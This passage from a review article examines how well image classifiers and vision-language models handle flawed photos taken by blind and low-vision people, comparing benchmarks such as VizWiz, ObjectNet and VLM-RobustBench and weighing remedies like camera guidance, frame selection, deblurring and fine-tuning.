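That split probably understates the effect of flaws. As in the larger VizWiz collection, the same photo can count as both clean and flawed. The two groups contain 9,142 photos, but only 7,147 photos have quality labels, so at least 1,995 are in both, or about half of the clean group. If VOLO did no better on these than on flawed photos in general, it would score about 68% on the remaining clean photos. The drop would then be 19 points without flaws, and flaws would add another 16. On this estimate, better photos would help more than the published figures suggest, but more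 than half of the drop would remain.

Several other differences could lie behind the rest:

- **Classes:** VOLO's ImageNet score appears to cover all 1,000 classes, while VizWiz-Classification has 200. The shared classes could be harder than average or easier. The CLIP study, which gave models the same number of options on both kinds of image, found a smaller average gap of 15 points.
- **Scenes:** ImageNet photos came from the web, where people usually post pictures of things they meant to show. A blind person's photo of a table lamp may also show a sofa, half a shirt and a good deal of wall.
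- **Labels:** Crowdworkers can miss an object, and some ImageNet names overlap, such as "table lamp" and "lampshade". Accepting any of several labels reduces this problem but can't remove it.
- **Frequency:** Ten classes appear in 5,005 of the 8,900 photos. Models did best on these, and their accuracy on rarer classes was close to the overall figure, so the imbalance doesn't explain the low scores.

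The choice of images, by contrast, presumably made the models score higher than they would have on everything that blind people photograph. The benchmark rarely includes photos too poor for people to recognise what they show, because the captions for such photos name no object, as in an example from Bafghi and Gurari's slides.

ObjectNet's workers, who were presumably sighted, took sharp photos of centred objects, and models still lost 40 points or more. Much of the drop on clean VizWiz photos may therefore come from home photos in general, whoever takes them. A developer who looked only at ImageNet results would be far too optimistic about an assistive app, but one who also checked ObjectNet would have had some warning.

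### Whether standard benchmarks pick the right model

Lower scores matter less for choosing a model if every model drops by a similar amount. The best evidence that this often happens comes from Taori and colleagues, who ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and checked how well standard accuracy predicted accuracy on new, unaltered images. They measured this with *r*², the share of the variation between models that a fitted line explains. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by ImageNet's own procedure, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. A standard benchmark can therefore rank models nearly correctly while greatly overstating how accurate they will be on new images.

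Robustness to artificial corruptions was a worse predictor of robustness to natural distribution shift. Across models with special training or more data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. As on VizWiz-Classification, training on more data helped most, but only a little. The best such model reduced the expected drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

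This is a strong case for standard benchmarks, but the models ranged from AlexNet, with 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, to networks about 30 points better. Over such a wide range, a line can fit very well even if neighbouring models swap places. A developer usually chooses between neighbours. The five models that did best on VizWiz-Classification were all within 3 points of each other on ImageNet:

| Model | ImageNet | All VizWiz photos | No labelled flaw | Any flaw |
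| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOLO | 87.0% | 57.2% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 53.5% | 56.0% | 46.9% |
| ViT-Large | 87.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 46.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 84.2% | 51.7% | 54.8% | 48.1% |
| ViT-Base | 86.0% | 51.6% | 54.9% | 44.6% |

ViT-Large beats VOLO by a tenth of a point on ImageNet but trails it by 5 points on flawed photos. With 5,193 flawed photos, that 5-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. ResNeXt-101 ranks last of the five models on ImageNet but second on flawed photos. The product-caption study found a similar pattern in newer models. Llama and Molmo were less than a point apart on good photos but 8 points apart on flawed ones.

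A model's lead on ImageNet-C, which also contains damaged images, tends to shrink on flawed photos taken by blind people. Bafghi and Gurari compared 90 models' scores on ImageNet-C with their scores on flawed VizWiz photos, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.56. A 10-point gain on ImageNet-C would therefore correspond to an expected gain of 5.6 points on the VizWiz photos. For blur alone, the slope was 0.42. Weak models scored about the same on both benchmarks, while strong ones did much better on ImageNet-C's artificially damaged images.

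A slope below one means that ImageNet-C overstates progress. It doesn't by itself change how models rank, because on a perfect line the best model on ImageNet-C would also be the best on VizWiz. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that models became good at ImageNet-C's particular corruptions because researchers designed robustness methods around them. Hendrycks and Dietterich had discouraged training on the corruptions themselves, but a method can suit a benchmark without using its images.

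The combined evidence favours using standard accuracy to shortlist models and photos taken by blind people to make the final choice. However, this evidence comes almost entirely from classifiers. The models Taori and colleagues tested predate CLIP, and vision-language models may not follow the same trend.

### Artificial distortions and vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) brings the ImageNet-C approach to VLMs. It applies 49 kinds of change to images from two question sets. Forty-two come in low, medium and high strengths, and the other seven, such as turning a picture grey, are either on or off, which makes 133 conditions. The main results are averages over nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families.

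How bad an image looked to people was a poor predictor of how much it lowered the models' scores. The table shows the average drop in score on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding on which the models scored 85% to 91% with clean images.

| Change to the image | Average loss in points |
| --- | --- |
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Conversion to grey | 3.2 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 |
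| Mild "glass blur", as if through frosted glass | 8.1 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |

The vertical flip did more harm than 39 of the 42 high-strength corruptions, and mild glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur. The worst losses, which reached 26 to 34 points depending on the model, came from strong resampling and from elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture. Saxena and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these changes disturb the small patches that vision transformers cut an image into, whereas darkening leaves the shapes inside each patch intact.

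Some of the loss from flips may come from the test itself. The researchers changed the images but kept the questions and answers. If a question asks which object is on the left, a horizontal flip makes the recorded answer wrong, so a model that answers correctly for the flipped image is marked wrong.

The benchmark also includes a useful check that many others lack. Each model answers the questions once with no image at all, and the difference from its normal score is its visual gain. A loss can then be expressed as a share of that gain:

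relative corruption error = points lost to the corruption / visual gain

Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% on MMBench with clean images and had a visual gain of 48.2 points, so it would have scored about 40% without them. Its largest loss from corrupted images was 26.3 points, or 55% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a set of 532 harder questions that rely more on reasoning, its visual gain was only 7.1 points, and corrupted images slightly raised its average score. That increase is weak evidence of robustness because the model barely used the images on this benchmark.

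Saxena and colleagues used no photos taken by BLV users, so it is unclear whether their results predict performance on such photos. Two of the patterns loosely match VizWiz-Classification, where rotated photos had one of the largest gaps and dark ones the smallest. However, flipping an image mirrors the letters on a tin, while holding the camera upside down only rotates them. VizWiz-Classification also leaves out most photos that were too dark for people to recognise, so its results can't show that darkness is harmless.

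Resampling is more relevant to assistive apps than colour inversion, mirroring or frosted-glass blur. An app may resize a photo before sending it to a server, and doing this badly could lower accuracy on pictures that the user took well. Blind people don't take colour-inverted or mirrored photos, and frosted-glass blur is a poor model of the blur caused by a shaking hand.

A direct test would run the same models on VizWiz photos with labelled flaws. If the models ranked in the same order, and the same flaws hurt performance most, developers could use artificial distortions for routine checks. The slope of 0.56 between ImageNet-C and VizWiz-Classification is a reason to expect only partial agreement.

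### Errors that a standard score cannot record

An ImageNet classifier must assign a label to every image, even a photo of the ceiling, and it is scored only on whether that label matches the correct one. "Pill bottle" is an ImageNet class, so a model that correctly labels a pill bottle gets full credit without identifying the medicine inside.

VizWiz-Classification contains photos taken by blind people, but it uses the same classification task as ImageNet and takes its labels from ImageNet's list. It therefore reveals lower scores and some changes in model rankings, but no new kinds of error. It also has no class for a liquid level indicator or a Braille notetaker, so it can't show whether a model recognises them.

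Changing the question and the scoring as well reveals new kinds of error. VIABench records whether an unprompted warning comes in time, EgoBlind includes questions whose correct answer is "I do not know", and the product-caption study marks a caption wrong if it leaves out the variety. None of these errors would appear in a classification score, however many photos the test contained. This is the strongest reason for specialised benchmarks, because neither a better ranking nor a correction for optimism can reveal errors that a test doesn't measure.

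Who takes the photo still matters for some errors. Blind users ask about expiry dates that turn out to be on the other side of the tin. Some older datasets pair photos with unrelated questions, but these are a poor substitute because a model can reject "what colour is the bus?" for a photo of soup much more easily than a question about the soup's missing date. For warnings about a walker's path, the task matters more than who holds the camera. EGOPASS-BENCH exposed many false alarms even though its footage came from people who could evidently see.

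### Leaked images and ageing photos

A public benchmark becomes less useful if its images end up in training data, because a model may then give memorised answers, which shrinks the gap the benchmark was meant to reveal. Barbu and colleagues point out that this had already happened by 2019, when researchers found that ImageNet and a popular dataset of bird photos shared some images.

ObjectNet has two safeguards against models being trained on its images. Its licence forbids using the images to adjust a model, and every image has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove just before they run a model. Copies collected by a web crawler would still have the border, so people could search training sets for them. This check requires access to the training set, and the developers of the models behind Be My AI and similar tools do not publish theirs.

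Training on photos that are merely similar to the test images can raise a score. In a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its images and tested it on others. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, and to 45% with sixteen. They considered this a small gain because earlier work on 11 other datasets had found an average gain of about 37 points with eight images per class. ObjectNet's random rooms and angles give a model fewer regular patterns to learn.

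VizWiz photos have no such protection against familiarity. A model trained on some of them may learn which objects and questions are common, and so do well on the rest without being any better for a new user. A high score on VizWiz questions without the images would be a warning sign, but it could reflect either memory or good guessing. This test would also miss a model that recognises a leaked photo, because the photo is withheld.

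VizWiz is also getting old. Its first question set came out in 2018 and the quality labels for its photos in 2020, so all these photos predate current phones and camera glasses. Newer cameras presumably produce fewer dark and blurred photos, and apps that tell users how to move the camera may reduce framing errors. The flaw rates Chiu and colleagues reported could therefore be too high for today's users. Packaging changes too, and a test on old photos might be too easy because models could have trained on years of web images of those products.

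Barbu and colleagues automated most of their collection process so that others could repeat it regularly. A similar routine with BLV volunteers would produce photos that no existing model had seen. If researchers also ran an older open model on the new photos and a newer one on the old photos, they could tell how much of a rise in scores came from better models and how much from easier photos.

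## Methods that make assistive vision more robust

Developers can reduce errors before the user takes the picture, while processing the picture, in the model, or after the model answers. Only changes made before the picture is taken affect what the camera records, so they can capture details that would otherwise have to be inferred.

### Guiding the camera

A user photographing a page must hold the camera far enough away to fit all the text in the frame but close enough to keep the letters legible. One participant told Hong and Kacorri, "I don't know how far away from the object to hold the phone".

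Cutter and Manduchi (2015), in *Towards Mobile OCR*, turned these requirements into a rule for documents. All four corners of the printed area must be visible, and a small letter must be at least 12 pixels high in the photo. Their software estimates the phone's position and angle, finds the nearest position that satisfies the rule, and gives a spoken direction towards it. They tried it with 12 blind people, using a sheet of printed markers instead of real text to study guidance separately from text recognition. An app would have to estimate the phone's position from an ordinary page or a crumpled packet, which is harder.

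Speech is too slow for fine adjustments. *AIDEN* (2025) describes an assistant that gives spoken directions while an object is near the edge of the picture, then switches to beeps and vibrations. It measures the distance between the object's centre (*O*) and the centre of the image (*C*):

*d* = √((*O*ₓ − *C*ₓ)² + (*O*ᵧ − *C*ᵧ)²)

The pulses quicken as *d* shrinks. This helps with framing, but only after the detector has found the right object.

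People can learn to use such cues quickly. A11y Paradise's *Supporting Blind Photography* summarises 2011 tests of two phone apps, EasySnap and PortraitFramer. Raters preferred EasySnap photos taken with feedback 58% of the time and those taken without it 29% of the time. PortraitFramer helps users centre a face. Eight blind and low-vision people using vibration and on-screen cues took an average of 13 seconds per successful photo. Seven others, using a later version that gave instructions, took an average of 5 seconds. All 15 succeeded within about three attempts. The second group may have been quicker anyway. A face is also an easier target than the small print on a tin.

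A11y Paradise's *Helping Visually Impaired Users Properly Aim a Camera* describes a test with six blind, six low-vision and six sighted people at a simulated bus shelter. Spoken directions brought them significantly closer to the suggested centre than the other kinds of feedback did. In *An Assisted Photography Framework to Help Visually Impaired Users*, blind participants with guidance took photos of similar quality to those of low-vision participants without it. The software targeted the part of the scene that stood out most. That suits a damaged sign, but on a food packet it could lead the user to the logo instead of the allergy warning.

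Other results favour touch. In a navigation study described in the literature review *How Can Haptic Feedback Assist People with Blind and Low Vision (BLV)* (2024), users ignored the audio because vibration seemed more precise. Stearns (2016), in *Evaluating Haptic and Auditory Directional Guidance to Assist Blind People*, warns that sounds can interfere with speech output and that users may stop noticing constant vibration. *Cross-Modal Guidance for Out-of-View Object Search in Simulated Prosthetic Vision* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which sound, vibration and visual cues conveyed the same information. Searches were about 25% faster with sound or vibration than with visual cues. The 19 participants were sighted and used a simulation of the coarse vision an implant might provide, so the result may not apply to blind people aiming a phone.

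Guidance can also reduce blur. One of the apps in *Scene Text Access*, a study with seven blind participants, vibrates when text is in view and reads it once the user holds the phone still. But guidance relies on computer vision and can fail for the same reasons as recognition. *Revisiting Blind Photography in the Context of Teachable Object Recognizers* reports that clutter made both the aiming feedback and the recognition less accurate. Participants tended to follow the feedback even when they knew it might be wrong.

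### Teaching a model which way to point

The right direction to give the user depends on their question as well as the object. If they ask what colour a shirt is, a photo that cuts off half of it can still show the colour, so asking for another would waste their time.

*Right this way* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether vision-language models could make this judgement, using 821 VizWiz photos with questions. In 300, the photo already contained the answer. In 291, human annotators agreed that moving the camera left, right, up or down might reveal the answer. In the other 230, moving it was unlikely to help.

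To create training examples, the researchers started with photos that a model had correctly answered questions about and cropped out part of the relevant object. If the model then failed, they labelled the cropped photo with the direction of movement that would bring the missing part back into view. If the model still answered correctly, the label was "leave it unchanged". They also paired photos with unrelated questions to create examples where no movement would help.

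| Model | All 821 photos, before training | All 821 photos, after training | 291 direction cases, before training | 291 direction cases, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 60% | not trained | 19% | not trained |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 53% | 63% | 1% | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42% | 58% | 10% | 44% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 31% | 47% | 4% | 45% |

Training helped all three models and made them less likely to give the opposite of the right direction, but they still got more than half of the direction cases wrong. "Left" was the right answer in 38.5% of these cases, so always answering "left" would have scored nearly as well on those photos, though it would have failed on all the others. A different training setup raised LLaVA-1.5 13B to 52% on the direction cases, but its overall accuracy was then only 54%.

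These models are old, and Google's Guided Vision now gives spoken camera directions in a consumer product. The test also allowed only one direction per photo. It did not cover whether to move closer or farther away, or how far to move, which a user needs to know.

### Choosing frames from a video

A video gives the model several chances to see the target. The simplest selection method scores each frame for sharpness, for example by measuring how strongly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and keeps the sharpest one. This can reduce blur and brief occlusion, but the sharpest frame may show the background, such as a tablecloth, instead of the target. An app can also select a frame too early. Cutter and Manduchi describe a reading app that took a picture as soon as it detected anything that looked like text, which could cut off the ends of lines.

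Giving a model several video frames avoids having to pick one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on blind volunteers' videos when given one frame per second than when given only the middle frame. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on EgoBlind videos with three models they had trained for the task. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Input | InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
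| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last frame only | 59.3% | 58.4% | 55.4% |
| Several frames, shuffled | 64.6% | 62.9% | 52.2% |
| Several frames, in order | 66.1% | 63.1% | 55.3% |

For InternVL and LLaVA, most of the gain remained when the frames were out of order, so it came mainly from the extra views rather than from information about movement. Qwen gained nothing. It had a fixed number of pixels for the whole video, so each extra frame reduced the detail in the others.

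The same limit matters for small print. Cutter and Manduchi treat a 12-point letter as 4.23 millimetres high. If it must be 12 pixels high in the image, the 480-pixel side of a 640 × 480 video frame can span only 169 millimetres. The printed area of their page is at least 190 millimetres across in either direction, so no camera distance would fit it all in the frame and keep the letters 12 pixels high. An app can avoid this problem by aiming with low-resolution video and then taking a full-resolution photo, as another of the apps in *Scene Text Access* does.

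### Repairing the picture

Rotation is the easiest flaw to repair, because turning a photo by 90 degrees loses no pixels. Finding the right angle is harder, especially when words on a packet face different ways. An app could run the model on all four orientations and compare the answers, but this would take about four times as much computation. Of the four models in the product test, Molmo could gain the most, because rotation hurt it far more than it hurt the others.

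Deblurring tries to restore contrast that blur has removed. Suppose *S* is the original contrast of a pattern, such as the strokes of a letter, and blur multiplies it by a factor *k*. The camera then adds noise *n*:

*B* = *k* × *S* + *n*

If the software knows *k*, it can divide by it:

*B* / *k* = *S* + *n* / *k*

With an original contrast of 100 and noise of 1, a large brand name might keep 80% of its contrast after blurring (*k* = 0.8). Deblurring divides by *k* to restore the contrast, which raises the noise to 1.25. Fine print might keep 2% (*k* = 0.02), so the same step raises the noise to 50, half the contrast of the restored letters. Deblurring therefore works best on large print, which a model could often read anyway.

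Newer restoration software avoids this noise by learning what sharp images usually look like. When the blurred pixels could equally be "100 mg" or "200 mg", it may produce whichever looks more plausible, in crisp letters. Learned enlargement has the same problem because it adds detail that the camera may never have recorded, whereas ordinary enlargement only spreads the existing pixels over a larger area. A restored label can therefore be more dangerous than a blurred one, because the model that reads it receives no indication that the dose was a guess.

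Garg and colleagues did not deblur or enlarge the photos in their product test, so its scores are a useful baseline for methods that do. For misframed photos, they propose generating several possible versions of the missing part and captioning each one. If the captions named different products, the app would have a reason to abstain. Matching names could still be wrong, because software trained on many Pepsi boxes might complete the cut-off Sprite Zero box as Pepsi every time.

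The Braille tests give some indication of how much image processing can help when it uses only the information in the photo. Software tools made GPT-5.6 Sol far more accurate on Grade 1 photos, but not on Grade 2 photos. Because the tools could do more than edit the image, cropping and enlargement may not explain all of the gain.

### Training on simulated flaws

A developer can blur, crop, rotate or partly cover clear photos and train a model to give the same answers as it should for the originals. The correct labels are already known, so this is much cheaper than collecting and labelling new photos. The training can teach a model to use evidence that remains after these changes, such as the colour of a packet or the first half of a word.

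The results depend on how closely the simulated damage matches real use. In the Braille tests, realistic synthetic images helped far more than plain drawings. Robustness training for ImageNet classifiers barely helped on VizWiz photos. Training on heavily occluded images did not make ordinary convolutional networks reliable on real occlusion. Adversarial training targets deliberate attacks and may reduce a model's ability to read.

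Garg and colleagues suggest choosing the simulated flaws to suit each model, such as rotated pairs of images for Molmo and blurred pairs for Llama. They point out that Molmo's training already used overlapping crops, but its accuracy still fell by 37 points when framing was the only flaw. The crops may have taught Molmo to combine parts of a complete picture, which helps little when the photo leaves out half of the label.

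### Fine-tuning on blind people's videos

Li and colleagues developed PAVE, a training method that uses EgoBlind videos and questions from blind people. They designed it to make answers more useful as well as more accurate. For example, "The mug is on the table" may be correct, but someone reaching for the mug needs to know it is to their right.

GPT-4o mini scored the original reference answers on direction, depth, safety, invented details, completeness and brevity. Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote the answers that scored below 85 out of 100, and four people checked the results against the videos. The final dataset has 4,762 questions about 1,302 clips.

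After learning from these answers, the model receives different instructions depending on the first word of the question. "How" and "where" lead to instructions about position and order, "what" to instructions about identifying details, and other words to instructions about making a clear decision. In the last stage, the model writes eight answers to each training question, and another model rewards them:

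reward = 2 × *C* + *S* / 5

Here *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *S* is a usefulness score from 0 to 5. A wrong answer earns at most 1 point and a correct one earns at least 2, so good wording can't make up for an error.

The table shows accuracy after each addition, on 1,091 test questions.

| Training | InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
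| None | 54.4% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Original answers | 55.6% | 53.1% | 52.2% |
| Rewritten answers | 62.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Rewritten answers with instructions by question type | 66.1% | 63.1% | 55.3% |
| Full PAVE, including rewards | 67.0% | 63.8% | 55.6% |

Rewriting the answers accounts for most of the improvement in InternVL and LLaVA, and the reward stage adds less than a point to any model. But the researchers rewrote the test answers in the same way, so part of the gain may come from learning the kind of answer that scores well on the test. An automated evaluator scored the answers, so the results don't show whether blind people find them more useful.

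Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PAVE also shortened InternVL's average answer from 10.4 to 6.4 word-pieces, which saves listening time. It did little for the hardest images. Every model tested failed both the example with severe motion blur and one in which the user had turned and the direction to the exit had changed. PAVE provides stronger evidence that training can improve how a model answers blind people's questions than that it can make the model robust to bad pictures.

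### Scoring guidance by users' preferences

Kim and colleagues used their pilot study with blind and low-vision participants to build VL-GUIDE-S, a model that scores guidance written by other models. The participants first rated descriptions for fear, actionability, sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. In a second round, they strongly preferred a consistent format of a brief overview followed by details. They also preferred versions that a person had edited, without knowing which ones those were.

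Twenty-five sighted annotators then helped produce 2,112 scored examples. Sighted people can't judge how frightening an instruction would be to a blind walker, so the researchers replaced fear and actionability with things the annotators could check in the image, such as direction, distance and hazards.

VL-GUIDE-S is fast because it outputs scores directly instead of writing out a judgement. A text-writing judge took 90 hours to evaluate a general set of about 14,000 image descriptions, or about 23 seconds each. VL-GUIDE-S cut the time by 97.8%, to about half a second each. At that speed, an app might use it to compare several draft answers before reading one aloud, but the study tested it only as an evaluator, not in an app.

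The researchers chose clear images with at least five detectable objects because, they argued, older datasets of blind people's photos don't reflect modern cameras. This makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves open whether VL-GUIDE-S would detect a confident instruction based on a blurred or badly framed photo.

### Adapting a model without losing its general skills

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing abilities. InternVL became less accurate on tool-use questions after PAVE training, even though its overall score rose. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the untrained model listing several possible actions, one of which happened to be right, but the model could also have lost some skills during training.

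Weight averaging is one way to limit such losses. A developer keeps the original model's weights, *θ*₀, and mixes them with the fine-tuned weights, *θ*₁:

*θ* = (1 − *α*) × *θ*₀ + *α* × *θ*₁

With *α* = 0.5, a weight that training changed from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. The aim is to keep most of the new skill while staying close to the general model. The mixed model runs as fast as either original, but the developer has to choose *α* using photos from blind users and from other sources.

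Test-time adaptation adjusts some of a model's parameters as new pictures arrive, for instance to make its predictions more confident, and needs no labelled photos. This might help with a lasting change such as a dim kitchen or a scratched lens. It could also make the model more confident in a repeated mistake, which a blind user may not catch. Teaching an app to recognise a user's own cane or keys from a few examples is safer in this respect, because the user supplies the correct name.

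PAVE and *Right this way* show that fine-tuning can help on BLV data, but both measured the results only on tasks related to the training. Neither tested weight averaging or this kind of unlabelled adaptation.

### Checking the answer

A user who doubts an answer can ask another model. On the flawed product photos, GPT-4.1 was wrong 25.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7% of photos. They probably fail together more often, because both are given the same damaged label. When the word "Sprite" was out of the picture, three of the four models identified the drink as Pepsi, so a majority vote would have made a user more confident in a wrong answer. Taking a new photo from another angle gives the second model a better chance of correcting the first.

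Follow-up questions are similarly limited, since a model that has misread a label may misread it again. Be My AI suggests asking whether the object is centred and in focus. This is often more useful than asking "are you sure?" because the answer may tell the user how to take a better photo. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, users of Be My AI rated its help in recognising blur at 2.92 out of 4, compared with 2.27 for Seeing AI.

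Participants in a study summarised in A11y Paradise's *Say It My Way* preferred to check medicines with a sighted person or by comparing several AI tools. A human helper can notice that a photo is unsuitable and guide the user to a better one. Some survey respondents had learned how to angle the camera from Aira's interpreters. Human help is not always slower. To find a product in a shop, 54.7% of respondents leaned towards human help, partly because a person can often infer where to go.

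Human helpers and AI services pose different privacy risks. When personal privacy mattered most, 55.8% of respondents would mostly or always use only AI, often because they found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with another person. When data privacy mattered most, 46.5% would mostly rely on a human. A human helper sees the photo, but an AI service may store it, and checking with a second service gives another company access to it. With an open model running on the user's own hardware, the photo can stay on that hardware. Such a model may be less accurate, though, since the open models in the product test did much worse than the proprietary ones on flawed photos.

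Some checks don't use a camera. Survey respondents mentioned ScripTalk, which identifies medicines through radio tags on their packaging. It works regardless of blur or lighting, but only on packages that someone has already tagged.

### Who should do the extra work

Garg and colleagues object to making blind people responsible for taking good photos. Users whose other disabilities make it hard to aim or steady a camera may find a stream of instructions tiring or impossible to follow. The researchers therefore argue that technical improvements should come first.

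That is a good reason to improve models, but it doesn't remove the need for guidance. Two cans of beans that differ only in the words "light red" could produce exactly the same image if those words lie outside the photo. No repair or training method could then tell the cans apart, except by guessing which is more common. Moving the camera or turning the can could reveal the words, or the user could ask someone to look at it.

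Remedies are easier to compare for poor framing than for any other flaw. Molmo's training on crops did not prevent a large drop in accuracy, and generating the missing part of an image produces a guess. Aiming apps helped people centre a face in seconds, but current evidence is much weaker for small print, and the best score for direction in *Right this way* was only 52%. Guiding the user to reframe the photo is therefore the right remedy in principle for missing text, though unreliable guidance could lead them to take several useless photos.

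The best way to handle blur depends on how much detail survives. GPT-4.1 still named most products correctly when blur was the only flaw, so better training might correct many of the remaining errors without any effort from the user. When the letters have blurred together, waiting for a steadier frame is more promising than deblurring, and the app can do this automatically while the user holds the phone.

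An app can also reduce the user's work by asking for another photo only when it needs one. The "leave it unchanged" label in *Right this way* trains a model to accept a badly framed photo if it already answers the question. For example, a photo of half a sleeve should be enough to tell someone the colour of a shirt, but someone checking a dose should be told which way to turn the bottle if the photo doesn't show it.
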